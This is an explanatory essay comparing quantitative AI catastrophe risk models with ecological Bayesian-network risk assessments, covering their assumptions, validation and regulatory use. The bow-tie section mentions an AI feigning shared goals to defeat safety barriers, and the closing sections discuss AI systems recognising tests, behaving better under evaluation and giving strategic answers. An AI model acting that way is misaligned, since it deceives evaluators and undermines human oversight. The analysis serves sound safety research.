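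*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps a wider debate, including the possible paths to human-level AI, how fast such systems might improve, whether safety research would help, and several ways people could lose control. It builds on an earlier diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The software can accept probabilities. Some arrows in the map represent causes, but others only mean that learning about one thing should change our opinion of another. Anyone using the map to predict the effect of a policy would first have to check which kind of arrow they were following.

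*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains why the team postponed asking experts for numbers. Asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is not much use if experts mean different things by the term or reject it. The team therefore tried a method from anthropology in which people sort cards bearing AI terms into groups and explain their choices. When the paper was written, they had tested it only among themselves. Their caution was reasonable, since ecologists had trouble with ambiguous questions even about water temperature, but it left the map without elicited probabilities.

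The team also planned to include what they call meta-uncertainties, such as the chance that the model is wrong. This is a good idea, but it requires a second estimate of the risk, for the case where the model is wrong. Suppose a model estimates the risk at 5 percent and we give it a 50 percent chance of being right. The total risk is then 2.5 percent plus half of the second estimate. If the second estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent, the total could be from 2.5 to 22.5 percent.

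### From single numbers to distributions

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, held an essay contest on AI risk, and some entrants replaced Carlsmith's single numbers with distributions. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts, and simulated the risk by drawing from the distribution of their answers for each step. Bates's best estimate was 1.6 percent, and Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. A follow-up using the average answers from the same survey put the risk at 9.8 percent.

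An invented example shows how the two figures can both come from one survey. Suppose half of the respondents give each of six steps a probability of 0.9 and the other half give each step 0.3. The average is 0.6, and 0.6⁶ is 4.7 percent. If a simulation draws an answer separately for each step, the typical run has three high and three low answers, which multiply to only 2.0 percent. About two-thirds of the runs fall below 4.7 percent, because three or more low answers bring the product under it. But the mean of the runs is still 4.7 percent.

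Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, since it is the overall probability of the catastrophe. The shape of the distribution helps in deciding whether to fund research. If the risk is probably very low but could be very high, research that shows which is the case could be worth a lot, and Bates recommends funding it.

Drawing each step's probability separately also repeats the error of averaging experts question by question. If the people who answer 0.9 to one step answer 0.9 to all of them, half of the runs should give 53 percent and the other half 0.07 percent, for a mean of 27 percent. Separate draws would give a mean of 4.7 percent because they mix optimists' and pessimists' answers into combinations that nobody believes.

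The follow-up changed the model's structure rather than its numbers. Carlsmith's chain considers only whether catastrophe happens, while the revised version requires it to happen before researchers find a reliable way to make AI safe and before some other disaster intervenes. In the survey, the median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving the safety problem was 2060. Because these dates are so close, safety often comes first, and the estimated risk fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

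Another contest entrant built a true Bayesian network of 11 nodes and estimated the risk at 1.7 percent by 2070, plus or minus 1.25 percentage points. The entrant, who specialises in modelling rather than AI, described several of the numbers as placeholders. Setting every input to its central value gives 1.6 percent, which makes the structure's contribution easy to see.

One arrow in the network almost halves the estimated risk. If the people deploying an AI can see that it is dangerous and uncontrollable, the chance that they still want it drops from 80 to 1 percent. Without this arrow, the chance would stay at 80 percent and the risk would be 2.9 percent. The network's advantage over a chain is that it represents people reacting to danger.

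The network also seems to include one obstacle twice. It assigns a 65 percent chance that AI of this kind will be affordable to build and a 65 percent chance that a workable design will exist, and treats the two as independent. Carlsmith's single estimate of 65 percent covered both. Treating them as one event would raise the estimated risk from 1.6 to 2.4 percent.

### The dispute over multiplying

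Carlsmith gave numbers mainly to make disagreement more productive, since a reader who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. The Bates survey supports this, because experts and non-experts gave similar answers to most questions but differed on whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that had already gained some resources. Non-experts put the chance of failure at about 50%, and experts put it at 75%. A single question about the overall risk would have shown that the experts were more worried, without showing which step explained the difference.

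One objection is that multiplying by more steps pushes any result towards zero. People seldom give a step a probability above 90 percent, even when it is almost certain. Adding five such steps at 90 percent each to Carlsmith's argument would lower its estimate from 5.1 percent to 3.0 percent without adding any real obstacle to catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares reversed the argument, treating catastrophe as the default that people avoid only if several things go right. Six requirements at 60 percent each give a risk of about 5 percent if all are needed for catastrophe, and about 95 percent if all are needed for safety. Both calculations use the same arithmetic, so the choice of which requirements to list has to rest on evidence about how AI development works.

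Carlsmith anticipated much of this and replied that compressing an argument can hide necessary steps. That is correct, and a direct estimate can hide them too. If a catastrophe requires six separate failures, someone who imagines it as one vivid story will probably overestimate its likelihood.

The chain also leaves out other routes. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks at least one of Carlsmith's three properties might seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add one or two percentage points, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled". The correction could be much larger. Two more independent routes, each with a probability of 5 percent, would bring the total to 14 percent. The 11-node network has the same gap. The probability table for its final node has 32 rows, but only two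 have a probability above zero, and both require the same four conditions.

### What a shared cause does to the chain

The objection most relevant to the numbers is that people don't fully imagine the earlier steps having happened. The chain rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, so the product is correct if each answer is conditional on all the earlier steps. It can be wrong when someone asked about the fifth step pictures the world as it is today rather than one in which the first four steps have happened.

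As with the oil terminal's safeguards, a hidden common cause can make the difference large. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems turn out to be good at hiding their aims, and that this affects the third, fourth and fifth steps. The probabilities of these steps are 70, 90 and 70 percent if the systems are good at it, and 10, 40 and 10 percent if they aren't. The averages are still Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 40 percent, but the probability of all three steps rises from 10 to 22 percent, and the total risk rises from 5 to 11 percent.

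Conditioning each step properly on the earlier ones would get this right. Once we learn that safe systems are much harder to build, it becomes likely that AI is good at hiding its aims, so the probability of the fourth step should be 84 percent instead of 65. If that step also happens, the probability of the fifth should be 66 percent instead of 40. Carlsmith tried to condition, and wrote that the fourth step becomes much more likely once the second and third are true, but outsiders can't tell whether he adjusted enough.

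Dependence can also lower the risk. Suppose the hidden cause is that AI misbehaves often and openly. Safe systems are then hard to build, but governments and companies become alarmed. If the three steps have probabilities of 70, 40 and 10 percent in that case and 10, 90 and 70 percent otherwise, the averages are again Carlsmith's, and the total risk is 2.2 percent. The same three averages can therefore produce a total risk of 2 percent or 11 percent. Evidence about how failures occur together would narrow that gap, but better estimates of each average wouldn't.

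### Newer methods

Nuclear engineers have estimated the risk of rare accidents since the 1970s by breaking each accident down into smaller failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. But AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the failure.

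Probabilistic risk assessment for AI, a 2025 framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts the engineers' method. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a few familiar scenarios. They consider harm from both competence and incompetence. Then they trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They place each risk in a band, record their assumptions and combine the results in a report card.

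Working backwards answers the objection about missing routes well, because it may find paths that a chain built forwards would leave out. The bands also avoid false precision. But combining bands requires a convention and may miss interactions, as with the ranks for Port Valdez. Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, and their description includes no test of the framework's estimates.

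*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates another engineering tool, the bow-tie diagram. The event in the middle is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. Causes are on the left, including an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals, and consequences are on the right. Barriers on both sides include tests for abnormal behaviour before the event and human oversight after it. The diagram makes it easy to count barriers, but the deceptive AI could defeat several at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates would repeat the oil terminal error.

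*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that uses language models to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network, and demonstrates it on Carlsmith's argument. The system reduces weeks of work to minutes, though Meyer says that the extraction is imperfect and its validation preliminary. A network extracted from one essay will also lack any considerations the essay omits. The system's speed could make it practical to compare several rival structures, as Sahlin and colleagues recommend.

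### Asking 272 experts directly

A modeller can also ask experts for the probability of catastrophe without specifying the steps that would lead to it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues did this in late 2025 with 272 experts and 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

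The experts spread their probability over five levels of harm between late 2025 and late 2030. They did this once for a world with business as usual and once for a world that adopts pragmatic safety measures. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5 percent, and the chance for competition between developers or states was 16.6 percent. With safety measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

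The Delphi study's 21.5 percent covers five years, while Carlsmith's 5 percent covers about fifty, and the Delphi study sets a much lower threshold for harm. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. The Delphi category also includes accidents and people misusing AI, as well as AI acting against human wishes. The gap between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that experts have become more worried. A closer comparison with Carlsmith's estimate is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues, whose forecasters gave roughly a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction this century.

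Direct estimates also depend on how the risks are related. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent. If the experts counted the same disasters under several headings, it could be as low as 21.5 percent. The categories certainly overlap, because an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits two of them. Competition makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so in a Bayesian network it would be a parent of several other risks rather than a separate kind of harm.

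The large panel makes the averages stable, but not necessarily accurate. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, mainly shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. In the reef study, 58 people did no better than a typical group of five to nine. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. They also acknowledge that experts may have imagined different paths to the same level of harm, so two experts who both answered 20 percent may disagree about how that harm would happen.

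Modellers disagree about whether it is better to ask experts for the total directly or to combine their answers to narrower questions. When a reader suggested asking cybersecurity experts for the total, Krys, who works on SaferAI's risk models, replied that narrower questions had worked better in the team's experience and that experts in its workshops had favoured them. Experts may well find narrow questions easier to answer, but that isn't evidence that combining their answers gives a more accurate total.

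The Bates survey asked the same people to estimate the overall probability and the probability of each step. Their overall estimates roughly matched the product of their estimates for the steps, which is some evidence against the claim that breaking the question down makes the answer too low. But people who see both kinds of question can adjust one answer to fit the other. A better test would randomly assign experts to estimate either the overall probability or the probabilities of the steps.

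### When the curve decides the answer

The clearest public test of a structural assumption in this field concerns a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. The forecast supports AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Part of the forecasting model projected the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model. One of its main targets was a curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

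Suppose the first doubling takes five months. All the later doublings together, however many there are, then take only another 45, because

5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length after 50 months, whatever task length it starts from. If AI can now do one-hour tasks, it will be able to do thousand-hour tasks in 33 months. If it can now do only 3.5-second tasks, that will take 44 months. A thousandfold error in the starting point thus delays the forecast by less than a year, compared with more than four years if task length doubled steadily every five months.

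In runs that used this curve, the arrival date depended mostly on the curve and the length of the first doubling. Wide ranges around the starting point made the model look more uncertain than it was. The full model also gave weight to steady doubling, but the curve still pushed a large share of the runs towards early dates.

The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms but defended the idea of acceleration. They argued that an AI that matches people on tasks of any length has an infinite task length by definition, so growth has to speed up at some point. This is a good argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should take 10 percent less time. At the end of 2025 they published a replacement model with later dates, mainly because they expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The dates again moved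 because the forecasters changed how the model represented progress, not because they had better measurements of current AI. The early dates may still turn out to be close, even though the curve behind them was badly supported.

The AI 2027 timeline model forecasts AI capabilities rather than the probability of catastrophe. It bears most directly on the first step of Carlsmith's argument, whose 65 percent probability looks low after the progress since 2021. Raising it to 100 percent and keeping the other five numbers fixed increases the total from 5.1 to 7.9 percent, but those numbers should probably change too. If powerful AI arrives decades before 2070, the argument's deadline, safety researchers have less time to prepare and any failures have more time to grow.

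## Validating and updating models of events that have not happened

We have no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check Carlsmith's six probabilities. Ecologists face a milder version of this problem when a proposed activity has little or no environmental precedent. They built risk models for seabed mining before any commercial mine opened, and for altered mosquitoes before the first release.

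### Seabed mining before the first mine

*Causal Approach to Determining the Environmental Risks of Seabed Mining* models the risks of removing metal-rich nodules from the floor of the Baltic Sea. The researchers interviewed three geologists and eight ecologists separately and drew a causal map with each. The combined map had 53 variables and 96 arrows. The researchers turned 18 of the variables into a Bayesian network and filled in its probability tables with one geologist and two ecologists. Three other experts checked the arrows one by one, so the structure received a wider review than the probabilities.

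No measurements went into the tables. If machines mine 75 percent of a block, the network gives a 58 percent probability that 81 to 100 percent of the animals living in the sediment die. Much of this result is arithmetic. The team assumed that mining kills animals in proportion to the area mined, and calculated:

total deaths = direct deaths + indirect deaths × (1 − direct deaths)

If 75 percent die at once, the sediment cloud and other indirect effects need to kill only 24 percent of the survivors for the total to reach 81 percent. It is harder to estimate how many survivors these effects would kill. The most likely of the network's five possible answers had a probability of 24 percent, when an even spread would give each 20 percent, so the experts were close to saying that they didn't know. The team stressed this uncertainty and suggested that regulators could allow one mine and wait for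 evidence from it before permitting others.

*Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining* (Kaikkonen, Clark and colleagues, 2024) drew on more evidence. In 2015 a company failed to get consent to mine phosphate on the Chatham Rise, off New Zealand, partly because the effects of stirred-up sediment were uncertain. Researchers later dragged a modified plough and a harrow across part of the seabed there, and sampled the animals immediately afterwards and again a year later. They also exposed live sponges and corals to sediment in a laboratory. Experts combined these results with their own judgement in a network of 73 nodes and 154 arrows. The network predicts that most groups of animals decline by 60 to 100 percent in a heavily mined block, with declines of 20 to 60 percent in the unmined strip alongside.

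Kaikkonen and colleagues used the measurements to build the network, so none were left to test it. Instead, the experts discussed the results in a series of meetings and were satisfied with them. The researchers rate their confidence in each group of variables as moderate or low, and acknowledge that a ploughed patch of seabed is not equivalent to a mine. They also left out seabirds and marine mammals, which they consider essential in a real assessment. They could have created a small test by asking the experts to predict the one-year samples before seeing them.

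Two of their choices are harder to defend. They skipped a numerical sensitivity analysis because experts had supplied most of the structure and numbers, but that is when such an analysis is most useful, since it shows which judgements to question first. They also gave contaminants released from the sediment a low weight because few studies had examined them, but a lack of studies is no reason to assume that an effect is small. In the Baltic network, contaminants were the strongest indirect cause of death, though the two seabeds may differ. Someone modelling AI risk would make the same mistake by giving a route to catastrophe a low probability because nobody had studied it.

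### Mosquito releases as a test

*Risk Associated with the Release of Wolbachia-Infected Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes* (Murray, Jansen and De Barro, 2016) describes a Bayesian network for a release in Queensland, Australia, of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them worse at spreading dengue fever. Scientists, regulators and residents helped identify 109 possible hazards. The network gave a 46 percent probability that the release would miss its planned date, and a 12.5 percent probability that it would cause more harm over 30 years than leaving the mosquitoes alone.

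The release went ahead on time, which is very weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast so close to even odds. The forecast may also have affected the outcome, because regulatory approval was the main obstacle in it and the project used the completed analysis to help find a regulator. The forecast of harm can't be scored until about 2041, and even then it will provide only one case.

Murray, Jansen and De Barro also report the experts' direct estimates of 20 percent for missing the date and 10 percent for causing more harm. The final risk ratings used these estimates instead of the network's. On the project's scale, the network's estimate of 46 percent would have raised the risk of missing the date from "very low" to "low". The paper doesn't explain the gap, though doing so could have helped show whether the network or the experts' overall impression was wrong. The workshops also encouraged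 experts to reach consensus and remove outliers, and the team counted the narrower ranges as reduced uncertainty. Some of the narrowing came from new research, but agreement alone adds no evidence, which is why the IDEA protocol doesn't require experts to agree.

*Risk Assessment on the Release of Wolbachia-Infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* reports that another panel, assessing a similar release, put the likelihood of more harm at 0.011 and the severity of the consequences at 0.8. The Queensland experts had put both at 0.10. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives about 0.01 in each case, so similar risk scores can hide a large disagreement about how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

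The stakes are higher with gene drives, because they spread a genetic change through a whole wild population. Landis and his colleagues have extended their networks to such uses of synthetic biology. In *Bayesian network-based risk assessment of synthetic biology*, Brown, Eikenbary and Landis (2022) simulated a gene drive for controlling invasive rodents, as an alternative to poison. The results of such a simulation depend on assumptions about breeding and inheritance, and the simulation can't show that those assumptions hold in the wild.

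One malaria project plans to collect such evidence in stages, releasing first sterile male mosquitoes, then a strain that produces mostly males but eventually dies out, and finally a self-sustaining gene drive. *Predicting the spread and persistence of genetically modified dominant sterile male mosquitoes* (Ickowicz, Foster and colleagues, 2021) modelled the first stage in a village in Burkina Faso. The model uses equations for movement and death rather than a Bayesian network, but it had the same shortage of data, so four independent experts estimated how far wild and modified males would fly and how quickly they would die.

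The team could check the estimates for wild males because other researchers had already marked, released and recaptured wild mosquitoes in the village five times. The team fitted the model to four of these experiments and used it to predict the fifth. Only 11 of the 365 trap counts fell outside the model's 90 percent ranges, compared with the roughly 36 expected, so the ranges were, if anything, too wide.

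The experts had expected wild males to fly much further than the fitted model implied. But every trap was within 500 metres of the release sites and houses, so the experiments could not have detected long flights. Either errors in the experts' estimates or the placement of the traps could explain the difference.

Ickowicz and colleagues then gave more weight to the estimates for modified males from experts who had been more accurate about wild males. *Quantifying the risk of vector-borne disease transmission attributable to genetically modified vectors* used the same kind of weighting and predicted that releasing modified mosquitoes would lead to between 6 and more than 1,000 times fewer human infections than a similar release of wild ones. Both studies assume that experts who are right about wild mosquitoes will also be right about modified ones.

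A risk assessment using the predictions for sterile males became public in May 2018, fourteen months before their release. One prediction was a 99 percent probability that no males would be more than 150 metres away twelve days after 5,000 were released. A release could contradict a prediction this specific. But releasing sterile males can't test a model of breeding, inheritance or effects on other species, all of which matter in the later stages. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts today's cyberattacks is still untested on attacks that only a more capable AI would make possible.

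### Proposals from the 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It acknowledges that nobody can fully validate a model of a catastrophe without observing the outcomes the model is meant to help prevent. Most of the paper's proposals therefore concern parts of a model, or how its owners maintain it.

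One proposal is to test parts of a model with controlled uplift trials, in which researchers randomly give some novice hackers access to an AI system and compare how many complete a task with and without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the result with the risk model's estimate before adding it to the model. The order matters because the seabed experiment could no longer test the Chatham Rise network once the experiment's results were in the network's tables.

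Trials of a realistic size will detect only large errors. SaferAI's simulated experts estimated that AI would raise the success rate for moving between a victim's machines from 65 to 70 percent. A trial would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level. It would need only about 40 in each group to detect a rise from 50 to 80 percent.

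A trial also can't measure how many new criminals AI attracts or how often they attack. SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed most about quantities like these, so trials would mainly test numbers the two panels already agreed on. Trials could be more useful for studying dependence. Jackson and colleagues note that ten factors have 45 pairwise correlations, which most current models treat as zero. If the same participants attempted several steps of an attack, researchers could see whether those who succeeded at one step were more likely to succeed at the next.

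Modellers can also test a model on the past by entering the AI capabilities of an earlier year and comparing the predicted losses with the recorded ones. The polar bear team similarly ran their network for 1996–2006 and learned how rough its tables were without waiting decades. Records of AI misuse, however, are much worse than those of sea ice. Sources differ widely on the damage from attacks, and incident reports rarely show what AI contributed. A good match would also mostly support the baseline, since a model can predict total losses well and still be wrong about the share that AI causes. Even the baseline will become harder to measure as attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

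The workshop participants also wanted modellers to keep a register of the assumption behind each number, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. In the ransomware model, an entry might state that newcomers have to pay a gang a deposit. If gangs dropped that requirement, the modellers would know to revise the number of attackers. Ecological guidelines have called for written reasoning since at least 2012, and the Chatham Rise team's confidence ratings are a short version of such a register. A register can contain only the assumptions that somebody notices, but it might have prevented the failure of the Irish phosphorus network. An entry stating that little phosphorus arrives through groundwater would have warned anyone who wanted to use the network where groundwater feeds the streams.

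The participants didn't agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that changes in the evidence, rather than a fixed schedule alone, should trigger updates. Triggers could include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of a recorded assumption. The Northwest Forest Plan combined both approaches by holding yearly reviews of species with new information, and the people who built its networks said this worked well.

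Scheduled reviews are still necessary because slow changes can go unnoticed. Nitrogen in the Neuse rose gradually, and no single measurement stood out enough to trigger a review. The same could happen with a gradual change in how criminals use AI.

The last proposal is to keep several models, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator enforcing a risk threshold needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low, but Jackson and colleagues warn that models covering only some scenarios may give lower bounds. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, and two models that disagree about the total loss might still rank the safeguards in the same order.

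Ecologists have had mixed results with rival models. The people who built the six herring models could agree on management while disagreeing about causes, but the three Neuse models all predicted chlorophyll rather poorly. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase our confidence, but this is true only if the models don't share their main errors. Two AI risk models that rely on the same benchmarks, list of attack steps and experts could easily give the same wrong answer, and averaging them would not correct it.

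### Where the comparison with ecology weakens

Attackers change their methods when defences improve, and defenders respond, sometimes during a single attack. Most current AI risk models are snapshots that leave out these responses. Modellers can add them, but each addition requires more numbers from experts. Ecological models also have to deal with people who adapt. Among the hazards that could lead to more harm in Queensland, the highest-rated was that residents would think dengue was gone and stop controlling mosquitoes around their homes. Unlike attackers, though, those residents were not trying to defeat the programme.

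AI also changes much faster than most ecosystems. The Chatham Rise researchers could return after a year and study the same seabed, whereas the results of a year-long uplift trial might apply to an AI system that few people still use. SaferAI's elicitation took up to a month for one scenario, so repeating it for nine scenarios after every major release would take a lot of work. Workshop participants doubted that there are enough resources for risk modelling to keep up.

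Much of the evidence is also confidential. The records of how people use an AI system belong to the company that runs it. Kaikkonen and colleagues put their probability tables and code online, but a detailed model of a cyberattack might help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues therefore propose sharing general findings widely and restricting the details to trusted technical bodies. They also suggest legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it, and a rule that an organisation can't audit a model it helped to build. These proposals are sensible, but restricting the details means fewer people can find mistakes.

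### When an AI system recognises a test

An AI system that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a coral's tolerance of sediment in a laboratory. Workshop participants listed this problem among their concerns about evaluations, and some AI systems already say during evaluations that they suspect they are being tested.

An AI system can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, but the suspicion makes good results harder to interpret. If a new version misbehaves less often than the old one but remarks more often that it suspects a test, it may be safer, or it may be behaving better only because it suspects a test.

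Suppose the probability that a new AI system is unsafe is 0.2. Safe systems pass a test 95 percent of the time, and unsafe ones pass 30 percent of the time. If the system passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.07

If unsafe systems recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, the same result gives

P(unsafe | pass) = (0.2 × 0.90) / (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.19

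The pass has then told us almost nothing. A failure also becomes less informative:

| Result | Probability of being unsafe, if unsafe systems pass 30 percent of the time | If they pass 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Fail | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The value of the test depends on how often unsafe systems pass it, which evaluators cannot measure using systems whose safety is unknown. They could deliberately train some systems to misbehave and test those, but these systems might be better or worse at recognising tests than one that became unsafe by accident.

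Running more tests helps less than it seems to. Suppose half of all unsafe systems recognise tests and pass 90 percent of them, while the other half pass 30 percent. The average pass rate is 60 percent. After ten passes, an evaluator who used that average and treated the tests as independent would put the probability that the system is unsafe at 0.003, when the correct figure is 0.07. The tests are not independent because the ability to recognise them is a shared cause of passing, just as rough seas were a shared cause that made all the oil terminal's safeguards fail together.

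If AI systems act as simulated experts for the risk model, their ability to recognise tests could also affect the estimates they give. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may give biased or strategic answers when they recognise that someone is evaluating risk. The model could then combine a falsely reassuring test result with other numbers that are too low for the same reason.

### What the EU code and California law require

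The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks as well as estimate them. According to Jackson and colleagues, this applies to providers of the most advanced AI models. The code asks for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and the field has no consensus on what they are. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, SaferAI proposes that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance.

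According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier AI developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments. The law covers risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and largely lets developers choose their methods. SaferAI's networks estimate average annual losses, so they can't show how likely a single event of that size is.
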